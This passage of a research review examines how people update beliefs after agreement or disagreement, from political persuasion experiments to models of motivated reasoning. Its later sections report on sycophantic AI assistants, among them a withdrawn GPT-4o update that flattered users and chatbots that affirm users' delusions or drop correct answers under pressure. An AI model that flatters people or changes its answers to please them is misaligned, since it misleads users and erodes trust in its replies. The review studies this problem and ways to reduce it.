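Coppock calls this clear evidence of persuasion in parallel, and every estimated change is in the direction of the article. But among the online workers, Republicans moved about twice as far as Democrats. The difference is 0.59 points, with a margin of error of about 0.49, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Republicans also liked the flat tax more to begin with, so their larger change is what we would expect from asymmetric updating.

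Other explanations are possible. The article identified Paul as a Republican, which may have won over some Republicans and put off some Democrats regardless of the argument. A seven-point scale is also coarse, so equal changes in opinion can produce unequal changes in people's answers. In Coppock, Mutz and colleagues (2023), *Conversation Among Critics*, the political scientist John Sides asked whether a case where one party moves two or three times as far as the other should count as parallel. The flat-tax experiment is good evidence that disagreement can persuade people, but not that it persuades them as much as agreement does.

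### The death-penalty study of 1979

The best-known evidence against parallel updating comes from Lord, Ross and Lepper. In the 1970s, they surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates and selected 24 firm supporters and 24 firm opponents of the death penalty. Each student read two invented studies, one finding that executions deter murder and one finding that they don't, along with criticisms of each study and replies to those criticisms. The students wrote short essays about the studies and reported how their attitudes had changed, on a scale from −8 to 8.

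By the end, supporters said they had moved 1.5 points further in favour of the death penalty, and opponents 1.7 points further against it. Lord, Ross and Lepper concluded that the same mixed evidence had moved the two sides further apart.

In some of their own results, both sides moved the same way. Students who had seen only a study's main finding reported moving toward it, whether they supported or opposed the death penalty. Supporters moved by 1.3 points and opponents by 0.4 after reading that executions deter murder, and by −0.7 and −0.9 after reading the opposite. Each side moved further toward the finding it liked, but the two sides reported moving in opposite directions in response to the same study only after they had read the details and criticisms.

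Guess and Coppock repeated the original experiment with 118 people, using the same mixture of evidence and the same questions. Supporters reported a change of +2.58 and opponents a change of −3.06, replicating the original result. The problem is that these figures measure how much people said their views changed, which may differ from how much they did change.

People can misjudge how much their opinions have changed. Someone who has just spent a long time defending a view may feel surer of it and report a shift, even though they would give the same rating as before. According to Guess and Coppock, none of the study's replications that compared ratings from before and after found that the two sides moved apart.

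Another problem is that the experiment had no control group. All the students read one study on each side, so the design could not separate the effect of the evidence from the effect of thinking and writing about the death penalty. For example, writing about the subject might lead supporters to report a shift of +2 whatever they read, while each study finding deterrence adds 1 and each contrary study subtracts 1. Supporters who read one of each would then report +2, as if mixed evidence had hardened their views. Those who read two contrary studies would report 0, and those who read two favourable ones would report +4. Comparing those groups would show that both kinds of study persuaded people.

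Guess and Coppock made that comparison in their death-penalty experiment, which had 287 supporters and 396 opponents. They randomly assigned each person two reports, each of which supported deterrence, contradicted it or was inconclusive. They counted two reports on the same side as two steps of evidence, one report on either side plus an inconclusive one as one step, and one report on each side as zero. The table shows how far each step moved people's belief that the death penalty reduces crime, on a scale from 1 to 7.

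| Initial view of the death penalty | Evidence for their side | Evidence against their side |
|---|---|---|
| Supporters | 0.12 points | 0.36 points |
| Opponents | 0.20 points | 0.31 points |

All four changes were in the direction of the evidence. Both groups moved further when the evidence opposed their view, which is the reverse of the pattern reported for AI. But the standard errors are about 0.1 and neither difference is statistically significant, and both groups had more room to move toward the opposing view. Supporters who read one report on each side averaged about 5.1 out of 7, so they could move up about 2 points or down about 4.

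Even the self-reported changes were in the direction of the evidence when Guess and Coppock compared people who had read different pairs. So the lack of that comparison was more misleading than the way the students reported their attitudes.

People on both sides did favor the evidence that supported their own view. Among the 118 people who read one report on each side, supporters rated the report that found deterrence about 4 points more convincing than the other, on a scale from −8 to 8, while opponents rated it about 2 points less convincing. Lord, Ross and Lepper had found the same preference. People can evidently think poorly of a report and still move toward its conclusion. Similarly, participants in the experiments by Rathje and colleagues called a disagreeing chatbot biased but became less extreme after talking to it.

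### When people know where their party stands

People often learn who supports a political argument when they hear it. Coppock calls this information a group cue and excludes it from the hypothesis, because learning that Republicans in Congress back a bill tends to raise support among Republicans and lower it among Democrats.

Baxter-King, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Endorsements vs. information*, compared the effects of endorsements and information in ten experiments on COVID-19, with 85,191 responses from US adults. In October 2020, telling people that Donald Trump had endorsed a vaccine lowered by 9 points the share who said they would probably get it, though the share rose among strong Republicans while falling among Democrats. Two years later, information about an expected winter surge and the benefits of boosters raised vaccinated adults' willingness to get a booster by 8 points,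 with no detectable difference between the parties.

The booster result is imprecise. The estimated difference between strong Democrats and strong Republicans is close to zero, but its margin of error is about 7 points, nearly as large as the effect itself. Two other messages, about how contagious the virus had become, had no measurable effect on unvaccinated people. Baxter-King and colleagues count those results as parallel too, since neither party moved, but a message that persuades nobody can't show whether agreement and disagreement work equally well. Their experiment on mask guidance is stronger evidence. Telling people that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommended an option raised support for it by 6 points, and the researchers could rule out a difference of more than 5 points between the parties.

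Tappin, Berinsky and Rand tested whether knowing a party leader's position makes people disregard arguments against it. In the experiment, described in MIT Sloan's *Americans are more receptive to counter-partisan messages than previously thought* (2023), more than 5,000 people who had voted for Donald Trump or Joe Biden gave their opinions on policy issues after seeing their leader's position, an argument against that position, both, or neither. For example, some Trump voters read that the CIA had found that waterboarding rarely produced reliable intelligence, and some of them also learned that Trump approved of waterboarding.

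Suppose the argument alone moves people 0.5 points one way and the leader's position alone moves them 0.3 points the other way. If people who see both give each full weight, they should end up 0.2 points toward the argument. If loyalty makes them discount the argument, they should end up closer to the leader's position. Tappin, Berinsky and Rand found the first pattern. Rand and Tappin write in MIT IDE's *Have we become too partisan to be swayed?* that they had expected the argument to have less effect on people who knew their leader's position. Brailey and Kelly, in *A Robustness Reproduction of Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023)*, reanalysed the data independently and got the same results.

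Some participants must have known their leader's position already, which would make the groups more alike and the test weaker. But the cue did change people's attitudes, so it was new to enough of them to matter. A larger limitation is that every argument opposed the leader's position. The experiment shows that party loyalty didn't stop opposing arguments from persuading people, but it doesn't compare them with arguments that agreed with the leader. Loyalty might also matter more when people are told which party the messenger favours. In the experiment by DiGiuseppe and Robison, people moved less when they had read that the AI favoured the other party.

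### Recent findings of unequal responses

Hostility may stop the two sides from moving together. *Evidence Can Change Partisan Minds but Less So in Hostile Contexts* (Kim, 2025) reports two survey experiments in which both welcome and unwelcome information persuaded partisans under ordinary conditions. People led to feel adversarial dismissed more of the unwelcome information, and the two sides disagreed more after considering the same material.

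How an argument is made may have a similar effect. In experiments by Yamil Velez and Patrick Liu, the language model GPT-3 wrote arguments against each participant's deeply held positions. According to Wippell's *What Drives Polarization?*, they concluded that how people argue matters as well as what they argue about. An assistant that objects politely is closer to the ordinary conditions in Kim's experiments than to the hostile ones.

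*Achieving persuasion or avoiding resistance* (2025) reports a 1,101-person experiment in which appeals to the other side's values lost more support than appeals to people's own values gained. This difference concerns the reasons people heard, not whether the message agreed with their position.

A study of messages about Trump's prosecution provides weaker evidence. PsyPost's *Elite rhetoric about Trump's prosecution had limited impact* reports that the prosecutor's message made people who leaned Republican slightly more opposed to retaliation, such as firing the prosecutor, but had no such effect on strong Republicans. Only a direct comparison of the two groups could show that they responded differently.

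### Beyond the survey

Researchers can't observe the same person both with and without a message, so these experiments estimate only averages, which can hide people who didn't move or who moved the other way. *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* (Kuhn and Lao, 1996) found that mixed evidence occasionally pushed people from a moderate position to a more extreme one. Many users could therefore ignore an assistant's objections even if the average user does not. But many might also ignore its agreement, and parallel average shifts give no reason to expect users to ignore objections more often than agreement.

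Nearly all the messages also contained facts or arguments, and Paul's article was 1,000 words long. The fact that opposite sides move the same way after reading an article is no evidence that they would do so after reading a verdict given without reasons.

Participants had also agreed, often for pay, to take a survey and read what the researchers gave them. In *Conversation Among Critics*, Sides argues that experiments in natural settings probably produce smaller effects, and Diana Mutz objects that most survey experiments never check whether participants believed the information. If people skip unwelcome messages outside a survey, surveys will overstate the effect of disagreement more than the effect of agreement.

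Opinion polls show opposing groups moving in the same direction on some issues and apart on others. Between 2001 and 2019, support for same-sex marriage rose in all 25 groups of Americans that the Pew Research Center tracked, by 28 points among Democrats and 16 among Republicans. The parties held almost identical views on abortion in the 1970s and 1980s but have since moved apart. Coppock suggests that the two sides may have heard different arguments and party cues about abortion, or that people may have changed parties to match their views.

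An assistant could separate its users in the first of these ways. In the 5-point example, both sides read the same message and stayed 40 points apart. If an agreeable assistant instead gave supporters an argument for the policy and opponents an equally persuasive argument against it, supporters would rise to 75 and opponents would fall to 25. The gap would grow to 50 points, even though everyone moved the same 5 points toward the argument they read.

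## Models of motivated reasoning and what could tell them apart

If a user responds less to an AI's disagreement than to its agreement, the reason may be what they want to believe, what they already believe, or how much they trust the AI. Researchers have modeled each possibility, and several of these models predict the same changes in belief.

### Wanting to be right and wanting a particular answer

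Ziva Kunda (1990) distinguished between two goals that can guide reasoning. People with an accuracy goal try to reach the correct conclusion, whatever it is, while people with a directional goal want to reach a particular one. Kunda argued that people with a directional goal can't believe whatever they like, because they need reasons that seem sound to them. Charles Taber and Milton Lodge (2006) applied the idea to politics. Their participants rated arguments for their own side as stronger and put more effort into arguing against opposing ones.

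If people protect their beliefs by finding flaws in unwelcome arguments, better reasoners might be more biased. *Bayesian or biased?* tested this by comparing people's political beliefs with an unbiased Bayesian benchmark. People who scored higher on a test of analytic thinking ended up closer to the benchmark, and the study found little evidence that analytic thinking increased political bias.

Economists often treat the two goals as a trade-off. In *The Supply of Motivated Beliefs* (2021), a person weighs the benefit of believing something good against the wish to be accurate. A simple version is to choose the belief b that maximises

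m × b − (b − p)²

where p is the probability that the evidence supports and m is the strength of the motive. The best choice is b = p + m/2. If m is 0.2 and the evidence supports a probability of 80%, the user will believe the claim with 90% confidence. If an AI's objection then lowers p to 57%, the user's belief falls to 67%. That is the same 23-point fall as for an unbiased user, so someone can hold a belief partly because they like it and still respond fully to disagreement.

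### Separate weights for good and bad news

Other models let the motive change how strongly people respond to evidence. Thaler (2020), in *The Fake News Effect*, describes a family of updating rules that includes Bayes' rule as a special case:

log(new odds) = ζ × log(old odds) + κ × log(likelihood ratio)

The number ζ is the weight a person puts on their earlier belief, and κ is the weight they put on the new evidence. Under Bayes' rule, both equal 1. A person with κ below 1 responds too weakly to evidence. A person with ζ above 1 exaggerates what they already believed, whatever the new evidence is.

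To test for asymmetric updating, researchers give people signals of known accuracy and use a regression to estimate κ separately for good and bad news. Suppose someone is 50% sure that they scored in the top half on an intelligence test and receives a hint that is right 75% of the time. By Bayes' rule, they should move to 75% after good news or 25% after bad news. If their κ is 0.6 for good news and 0.4 for bad news, they will instead move to 66% or 39%. They respond too weakly to both, but more weakly to the bad news.

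David Eil and Justin Rao (2011) and Markus Möbius and colleagues (2022) found that people gave more weight to good news about themselves than to bad news, but other researchers often haven't. Thaler lists three studies in which people updated more after good news and five that don't support that conclusion. People in these experiments respond far too weakly to all news, which can make it hard to detect a difference in how they respond to good and bad news.

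Good news is also different from agreement. A user who is 80% sure that a mole is cancerous hopes to be wrong, so an AI that disagrees gives them good news. If κ is larger for good news, this user should respond more strongly to disagreement than to agreement. Most experiments on AI agreement can't separate the two, because people usually want the views they defend to be true.

A related dispute concerns optimism about the future. Tali Sharot and colleagues (2011) asked people to estimate their risk of misfortunes such as a serious illness, told them the average risk of each, and asked again. People changed their estimates more when the average risk was lower than they had estimated. Punit Shah and colleagues (2016) replied that this pattern can appear without any optimism.

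For example, a non-smoker might correctly believe that 20% of people get a certain lung disease and put their own risk at 10%. They learn nothing new from hearing that the average is 20%, but a researcher who compares that average with their 10% would record that they ignored bad news. If more people put themselves below the average than above it, the researcher's mistake makes people look unresponsive mainly to bad news.

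Sharot's group reported that the effect survived further checks. But Jason Burton and colleagues (2022) found a similar asymmetry for neutral events, where neither direction was good news. Optimism does not easily explain this, which suggests that the method itself can create the pattern. *What Does It Mean to be Biased* (Hahn and Harris, 2014) stresses the need to compare people with an optimal model, because its predictions can differ from what researchers intuitively expect.

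### A motive that looks like prior knowledge

Coppock's experiments found that people on opposite sides of an issue usually move in the same direction after reading the same message. This doesn't rule out motivated reasoning. Little and Nunnari (2025) explain in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?* that someone who believes a claim because they want to will respond to new information much like someone who believes it because of real evidence. They build on a formal treatment that Andrew Little published the same year.

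Suppose two people have seen the same evidence, which supports a 50% probability that a policy works. One wants the policy to work, and this motive multiplies their odds by 4, giving a belief of 80%. The other wants it to fail and divides their odds by 4, giving a belief of 20%. Both then read a study with a likelihood ratio of 1/3.

| Person | Before the study | After the study |
|---|---|---|
| Wants the policy to work | 80% | 57% |
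| Has no preference | 50% | 25% |
| Wants the policy to fail | 20% | 8% |

Everyone's odds fall by the same factor, so the people with motives update in parallel but, measured in odds, stay about as far from the unbiased answer as before. A fourth person who started at 80% because they had seen good evidence for the policy would also fall to 57%. A researcher who saw only the two ratings could not tell this person from the first.

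An assistant could therefore change users' beliefs by the same amount when it agrees as when it disagrees, and still leave them too sure of what they want to believe. Equal effects show only that users respond to what the assistant tells them.

Motives may also make people respond less to evidence. In the model of elections in *Motivated Reasoning and Democratic Accountability* (Little, Schnakenberg and Turner, 2022), motivated reasoning leads voters with different preferences to hold different beliefs and reduces how much a politician's performance influences what voters believe. If AI users became less sensitive to evidence in this way, they would respond too little to the AI's disagreement, but they would also respond less to its agreement.

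*Bayes or Pascal?* (Rigoli, 2026) treats belief as an unconscious decision, like Pascal's wager that believing in God is worth the risk of being wrong. In this model, the mind first uses Bayes' rule to calculate how probable each hypothesis is. It then works out the expected value of accepting each hypothesis and accepts the one with the higher value. Confidence is the difference between the two values.

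To see what this implies for disagreement, suppose accepting a claim is worth 10 to a user if it is true and 4 if it is false, while rejecting it is worth 0 if it is true and 10 if it is false. If the claim is true with probability p, accepting it has an expected value of 10p + 4(1 − p), and rejecting it has an expected value of 10(1 − p). The user will accept the claim if p is above 37.5%.

If an objection lowers p from 80% to 40%, this user will keep the claim, while someone with no stake in it would give it up. But the user's confidence will fall from 6.8 to 0.4. With fixed values like these, the model can explain why people keep an answer after an AI disagrees, but not why they would remain just as sure of it.

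### News that contained no evidence

Thaler developed an experiment to separate people's motives from their earlier beliefs. Participants guessed numbers such as the US murder rate in 2016, and earned the most by giving an answer they thought was equally likely to be too high or too low. They then read a message that the true number was higher or lower than their guess. The message came from either "True News", which was always right, or "Fake News", which was always wrong, and participants estimated the chance that it came from True News.

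Someone who gives such a guess thinks both sources are equally likely to send either message. The message therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1, and under Bayes' rule trust in the source should not depend on whether the message was "greater" or "less". Wanting the murder rate to be high or low could make trust depend on the message, but giving too much weight to earlier beliefs or too little to new evidence would not.

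The main analysis covers 897 Americans who preferred one party to the other. On political questions, they thought messages favouring their party's view were 9.1 percentage points more likely to be true than messages against it (standard error 0.6 points). A second experiment a year later confirmed the result.

*The Fake News Effect* also compares these ratings with ratings of messages on neutral questions, such as the latitude of the centre of the US. Trust was 3.7 points higher for messages that favoured the participant's party and 4.8 points lower for messages that opposed it. So favourable messages raised trust about as much as unfavourable ones lowered it.

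The experiment also shows how motives can make mistakes harder to correct. False messages always told participants to move further in the direction of their error. Participants trusted false messages 6.0 points more than true ones on political questions, but not on neutral questions. A plausible reason is that people's mistakes about politics often lean toward what they want to believe.

Thaler models the motive as an extra piece of evidence that a person adds each time they receive news. Trust averaged 57.4%, so the 9.1-point gap implies trust of about 62% in welcome messages and 53% in unwelcome ones. An extra likelihood ratio of about 1.2 in favour of the welcome conclusion would produce this gap.

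The table applies that figure to a user who is 80% sure of a claim and wants it to be true. The strong reply has a likelihood ratio of 3 or 1/3, and the weak one 1.2 or 1/1.2.

| AI's reply | Belief without the motive | Belief with the motive |
|---|---|---|
| Strong agreement | 92% | 94% |
| Strong disagreement | 57% | 62% |
| Weak agreement | 83% | 85% |
| Weak disagreement | 77% | 80% |

With weak evidence, the user becomes 5 points more confident after agreement and doesn't change their belief after disagreement. With strong evidence, disagreement still lowers their belief by 18 points. A modest motive could explain why a bare objection seems to have no effect while a detailed rebuttal works. These numbers are only an illustration, because the motive behind a cherished belief could be much stronger than the average one in Thaler's experiment.

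Participants were also more likely to revise their guesses toward messages that favoured their party. This difference almost disappeared after accounting for how much they trusted each message. Trusting a message and believing what it says are nearly the same judgment in this game, so although the result might suggest that motives affect beliefs by changing trust, it doesn't show whether trust or belief changes first in an ordinary conversation.

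*Good News Is Not a Sufficient Condition for Motivated Reasoning* (2020) uses the same approach to find out which kinds of question evoke motivated reasoning, and concludes that a welcome answer alone isn't enough to evoke it.

### Why most experiments can't isolate the motive

Most other experiments change more than how welcome a message is. *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning* (Tappin, Pennycook and Rand, 2020) criticises two common designs. In one, researchers describe the same study as reaching either a welcome or an unwelcome conclusion. In the other, they attribute the same information to a source participants like or dislike politically. Both designs also change other things that affect people's reasoning, such as how plausible the information seems.

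For example, someone who has good evidence that waiting periods for guns reduce suicides should be more suspicious of a study that finds no reduction. If they look harder for flaws in that study, they may be trying to protect their belief or to be accurate. Experiments that compare an agreeing AI with a disagreeing one have the same problem, because readers may find the two replies different in how plausible they are as well as how pleasant they are to read. Kim also argues that earlier research doesn't justify the view that partisan motivated reasoning is pervasive or inevitable.

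Lilley and Wheaton (2024) tried to isolate the motive in another way, by presenting information either as a fact or as a hypothetical. People have less reason to defend a belief against something that may not be true. According to Little and Nunnari, people changed their beliefs less when the information was presented as fact, especially when it was unfavourable. However, part of the difference could come from honest doubt, because people can question a real claim but are asked to assume that a hypothetical one is correct.

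Little and Nunnari instead changed the order of the information. Under Bayes' rule, people who have seen the same facts should end up with the same belief, whatever order they saw them in. But if a fact creates a motive, it should have more influence when people learn it first, because the motive can then affect how they interpret the later facts.

Their first experiment used real US ballot proposals that had supporters and opponents in both parties, such as a 2024 proposal for ranked-choice voting in Colorado. Participants learned which party's politicians had endorsed a proposal either before or after reading reasons for or against it. An endorsement from their own party had more than twice as much influence as a reason in favour, but learning about it before the reasons did not increase its effect. The researchers found no evidence that party loyalty changed how people processed the reasons.

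In the second experiment, the researchers randomly assigned participants to argue for or against a proposal. Among those who learned their side only after reading the information, people arguing in favour were about 7% more likely to say they would vote for the proposal than people arguing against it. Among those who knew their side from the start, the difference was nearly 12%. In this group, the two sides' beliefs had begun to diverge while they were reading, which explained about half of the extra difference.

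This suggests that having to argue for a side biases people more than party loyalty alone, at least on subjects where neither party has a fixed position. This bias may help explain why opinions hardened in the debates that Salvi and colleagues studied, where many participants defended a side they had not chosen. A user who asks an AI an open question may be less biased than one who has spent several messages defending an answer.

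### Reasonable distrust of an AI that disagrees

People can also distrust a source that disagrees with them even if they don't want to protect a belief. The economists Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro (2006) showed that someone who is unsure how good a news source is should think better of it when its reports match what they expect.

The user in the earlier example is 80% sure of a claim and thinks a chatbot is equally likely to be reliable (right 90% of the time) or worthless (right half the time). They should expect a reliable chatbot to disagree 26% of the time:

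0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.26

A worthless chatbot would disagree 50% of the time. Disagreement therefore raises the chance that the chatbot is worthless from 50% to 66%. If it is reliable, the claim now has a 31% chance of being true. If it is worthless, the chance is still 80%. Weighting these by how likely each kind of chatbot is gives the user's new belief:

0.34 × 31% + 0.66 × 80% ≈ 63%

The table repeats the calculation for users who are less sure or more sure at first.

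| Initial belief | Belief after agreement | Chance that the chatbot is worthless | Belief after disagreement | Chance that the chatbot is worthless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 70% | 50% | 30% | 50% |
| 80% | 90% | 40% | 63% | 66% |
| 99% | 99.6% | 36% | 97.7% | 82% |

Very confident users will strongly distrust a chatbot that disagrees with them, but in every row, agreement multiplies the user's odds by 7/3 and disagreement divides them by 7/3. So reasonable distrust of this kind can't explain why a single disagreement would have less effect than a single agreement.

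The distrust matters more when the user asks the chatbot about something else. The user who began at 80% should expect it to be right on an unrelated yes-or-no question 74% of the time after one agreement, but only 64% of the time after one disagreement. A chatbot that begins with an objection may therefore have less influence later, even if the user weighs everything correctly.

Distrust can make people update more after agreement than after disagreement if they consider only the likelier explanation of a chatbot's answer. *Biased Agents, Extreme Beliefs* (2026) studies how people choose between competing explanations of the same information. Under Bayes' rule, the user should give some weight both to the chatbot being reliable and to it being worthless, but they might settle on the likelier explanation and ignore the other. After agreement, the user who began at 80% would decide that the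 chatbot is reliable and rise to 97%. After disagreement, they would decide that it is worthless and stay at 80%. This can happen even if they don't prefer either answer.

Motives can also affect trust. In Little's *The Distortion of Related Beliefs*, someone who wants to believe that a politician is doing well may also come to believe that a critical newspaper is biased, because the two beliefs fit together. People who call a disagreeing chatbot biased could be doing the same or reasoning like the user in the table, and their ratings of the chatbot can't show which.

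*Sincere or motivated partisan bias in advice-taking* draws a similar distinction for advice from supporters of another party. People may be unwilling to take this advice, or they may sincerely think the advisers are less competent. If users honestly doubt an AI's competence, showing them how often it has been right should help, but this may do little if they dislike what it tells them.

Trust also depends on what people expect from a source. In *Breaking Through the Information Bubble*, Bronnikov, Tsakas and colleagues (2025) gave people identical information about the likely winner of the 2024 US presidential election from different media sources. They report that surprise influenced how people updated their beliefs. An objection from an AI that usually agrees may also be surprising, which could make it more persuasive than the same objection from a habitual critic.

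### Experiments that would separate the explanations

The table lists what each explanation predicts when a user is fairly sure of a claim and hopes that it is true.

| Explanation | After agreement | After disagreement | Experiment that would test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| More weight on good news | Larger change in odds | Smaller change in odds | Include claims that users hope are false, where disagreement should have the larger effect |
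| Motive that shifts belief once | Normal change in odds | Normal change in odds | Give users a reason to prefer one answer, and measure belief before the AI replies |
| Motive that acts on every reply | Change too large | Change too small | Give a reply with no evidential value, which should still raise belief |
| Lower sensitivity to evidence | Change too small | Change too small | Use replies of known accuracy |
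| Belief as a decision | Surer of the same answer | Less sure, but slow to switch | Ask for a probability and a chosen answer separately |
| Reasonable distrust | Normal change, more trust | Normal change, less trust | Tell users how accurate the AI is, which should keep trust steady |
| Settling on one view of the AI | Large change | Little or no change | Tell users how accurate the AI is, which should remove the asymmetry |

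One experiment could test several of these explanations. Participants would first rate how likely a claim is to be true. The researchers would then promise half of them a bonus if the claim is true and the other half a bonus if it is false, and ask for a second rating. Finally, participants would see a verdict from an AI that they know is right 75% of the time, and rate the claim again.

If the motive shifts belief only once, the two groups should differ at the second rating and then respond equally to the AI. If it affects how people respond to every reply, the groups should move further apart after the AI's verdict. Reasonable distrust should have little effect, because everyone knows how accurate the AI is.

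Suppose the bonus affects people as strongly as party preference did in Thaler's experiment, but only when they read the verdict. After disagreement, participants who began at 80% would end up at about 62% if they wanted the claim to be true and 53% if they wanted it to be false. If individual ratings had a standard deviation of 20 points (an invented figure), a study would need about 80 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting this difference. A small bonus may create a much weaker motive than a political identity or a quarrel with a friend, so finding no difference would not rule out motivated reasoning when people talk to an AI about politics or a quarrel.

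## Changes to assistants that have been tested on users

If people respond to disagreement, developers can help users correct mistaken beliefs by changing how an assistant agrees, objects and expresses doubt. Researchers have tried many such changes, but often measured only the model's replies. Fewer studies asked users what they thought of the assistant, and even fewer measured what users believed afterwards.

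### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and three days later it began withdrawing the new version because it noticeably flattered users. According to Lee, OpenAI traced the problem partly to a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users tend to rate replies that agree with them more highly, so this reward favoured agreement. It also weakened older rewards that had limited flattery. OpenAI added that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations could make the flattery worse.

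A document cited in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) records the withdrawal and describes a training reward aimed at reducing sycophancy. In the 2025 versions of its *Model Spec*, OpenAI tells models not to change their position just to agree with a user, and to keep the facts in an answer the same however the user words the question. In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks the model to be tactful without giving up honesty, and to let users reach their own conclusions. These guidelines don't describe how users' beliefs change when models follow them.

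### Instructing or training a model to agree less

The easiest change is to add an instruction. Lee describes a test by De la Rosa and Madisetti, of Georgia Tech, who ran 1,280 conversations between eight models and simulated users with delusions, with no human participants. Replies that affirmed a delusion became 73.8% less common when the models were told not to reinforce beliefs just to please the user, and 77% less common when the models also had to check their reply before sending it.

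Instructions don't always work this well. *SWAY* (2026) tested six models and found that a general instruction not to be sycophantic could backfire. Having the model reason through a counterfactual, such as the user having taken a different position, worked better. The models were also more sycophantic when the user stated a view more firmly.

A working paper from the UK's AI Security Institute found that a chatbot is less likely to be sycophantic if it converts the user's statement into a question (reported by the Associated Press, 2026). For example, "Films are getting longer" would become "Are films getting longer?" This result is about the chatbot's replies and doesn't show whether the change affects what users believe.

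Developers can also change the training. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023) used artificial examples to teach Google's PaLM models that a claim's truth doesn't depend on the user's opinion. This worked best when the researchers removed examples with claims the model could not judge for itself. *Pressure, What Pressure?* (Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues, 2026) split the training reward into five parts, including one for resisting pressure and one for factual correctness. Sycophancy fell in all five models trained this way, by up to 17 points on a test in which the user hints at an answer.

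Mohsin and colleagues want a model to ignore pressure but still respond to evidence, and training it to do one can make it worse at the other. A model that never changes its answer when challenged will score well on tests in which the user is always wrong, but it will also reject valid corrections. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) argues that efforts to reduce sycophancy should preserve a model's ability to change its answer.

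### Four versions of the same assistant

*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* is one of the few studies to test the same changes on both a model and its users. The researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini four sets of instructions:

- The objective version put accuracy before agreement, stayed respectful, and held its position unless the user offered new evidence or a good reason to reconsider.
- The mildly sycophantic version looked for reasons why the user might be right and disagreed very gently.
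- The strongly sycophantic version put agreement before accuracy.
- The ordinary version had no extra instructions.

All four versions got 53% to 54% of neutral knowledge questions right, so the instructions had not changed the model's knowledge, but they had greatly changed its answers under pressure. The researchers also gave each version 1,591 personal conflicts, describing each one once from each side. The strongly sycophantic version told both sides they were not in the wrong in 63% of conflicts, compared with 25% for the ordinary version and 19% for the objective one.

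Then 200 Americans each used one version to discuss three proposals: stronger content moderation on social media, a four-day working week, and a ban on single-use plastics. They rated their opinion and confidence before and after each discussion, which averaged between three and four exchanges. The table's second column comes from a test in which a simulated user repeatedly challenged the model's answers. The other columns come from the discussions with people.

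| Version | Model's final answers correct | Person changed opinion | Opinion moved away from neutral | Confidence fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | 36.1% | 19.0% | 13.9% |
| Ordinary | 59.6% | 37.7% | 28.3% | 3.6% |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% | 35.7% | 28.0% | 7.0% |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | 38.9% | 26.4% | 9.7% |

People changed their opinions about equally often with every version, but 75% of the changes after talking to the ordinary version were away from the neutral midpoint, compared with 53% for the objective version. This fits the idea that a less agreeable assistant makes people less extreme, but the evidence is weak. With about 55 changed opinions in each group, the 22-point difference has a margin of error of about 18 points, and probably more because each person took part in three discussions.

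The objective version also moved people 0.36 points further toward disagreeing with the proposals than the ordinary version did (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.56). If most participants began in favour of the proposals, the objective version's objections may have persuaded some of them. This result doesn't show that people moved away from their own first opinion. It also doesn't show that they became more accurate, because none of the proposals has a correct answer.

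The results on confidence are directly relevant to whether people ignore disagreement. Users' odds of becoming less confident were about five times as high with the objective version as with the ordinary one (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 13.6). However, confidence also fell more often with the strongly sycophantic version than with the ordinary one, which suggests that the ordinary version's rate of 3.6% may be low partly by chance. The objective version's rate was about twice the average for the other three versions, which was about 7%. The test comparing all four versions narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple comparisons.

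Average confidence rose by 0.38 points on a five-point scale, with no significant difference between the versions. Some of this rise may have happened anyway, since the study had no group without a chat.

Participants liked the objective version least. On five-point scales, they rated it 0.78 points lower than the ordinary version for respect, 0.64 lower for satisfaction and 0.52 lower for trust. The two sycophantic versions scored no better than the ordinary one, perhaps because the ordinary one was already agreeable. Conlon and Schwardmann similarly found that extra sycophancy did not make users like a chatbot more. The instructions changed both how much the assistant agreed and how it phrased its disagreement, so the study can't show which change participants disliked.

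In a second study, 198 people drafted two emails, received feedback from one of the versions and revised their drafts. People with the objective version added about 15 words on average, compared with 7 to 9 for the others, but their final emails were not clearly better. Another AI model graded the emails from 0 to 5, and the estimated difference in final quality between the objective and ordinary versions was 0.03 points, with a confidence interval from −0.13 to 0.18. The average improvement in the whole study was only 0.30 points, so an advantage as large as 0.18 would still be noticeable.

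### Challenging users and asking them questions

Lee also reports the results of Hall and Hart's experiment with validating, challenging and default chatbots. People enjoyed the validating chatbot more than the challenging one and were keener to use it again. Those who talked to the challenging one wrote longer replies, explained their thinking in more depth and felt they had learned more. The default chatbot had much the same effects as the validating one.

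Hall and Hart treat longer, more detailed replies as a sign that people were thinking harder. That is plausible, but people may also write more because they are arguing back, as they did after DiGiuseppe and Robison's warning of political bias. People can also feel they have learned something without their beliefs becoming more accurate, and the experiment did not test whether they made better decisions.

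An assistant could also ask users for their reasons or for alternatives they have not considered. This is a popular suggestion, but there is little direct evidence for it. The experiments on conspiracy theories didn't test it, because every participant explained their reasons. Asking might even do harm, since Little and Nunnari found that people who knew they would have to argue for a side became more favourable toward it as they read. "Why do you think that?" could have a similar effect, while "What would change your mind?" might avoid it. An experiment could ask people one of these questions or neither, then give everyone the same evidence.

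### Presenting both sides

In *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (Sun and Wang, 2026), 224 people discussed self-driving cars with a chatbot based on GPT-4o. The chatbot either adapted to the user's opinion and argued for it, or kept presenting both benefits and risks. It also either praised the user or kept a neutral, professional tone. All four versions drew on the same information about the cars.

People who received the balanced view were more irritated and looked harder for flaws. Their average score for this was 2.75, compared with 2.09 for people whose chatbot adapted to them. How authentic the chatbot seemed, on a scale from 1 to 7, depended on the combination of content and tone:

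| Tone | Adapted to the user | Presented both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Complimentary | 3.55 | 4.03 |
| Neutral | 4.09 | 3.71 |

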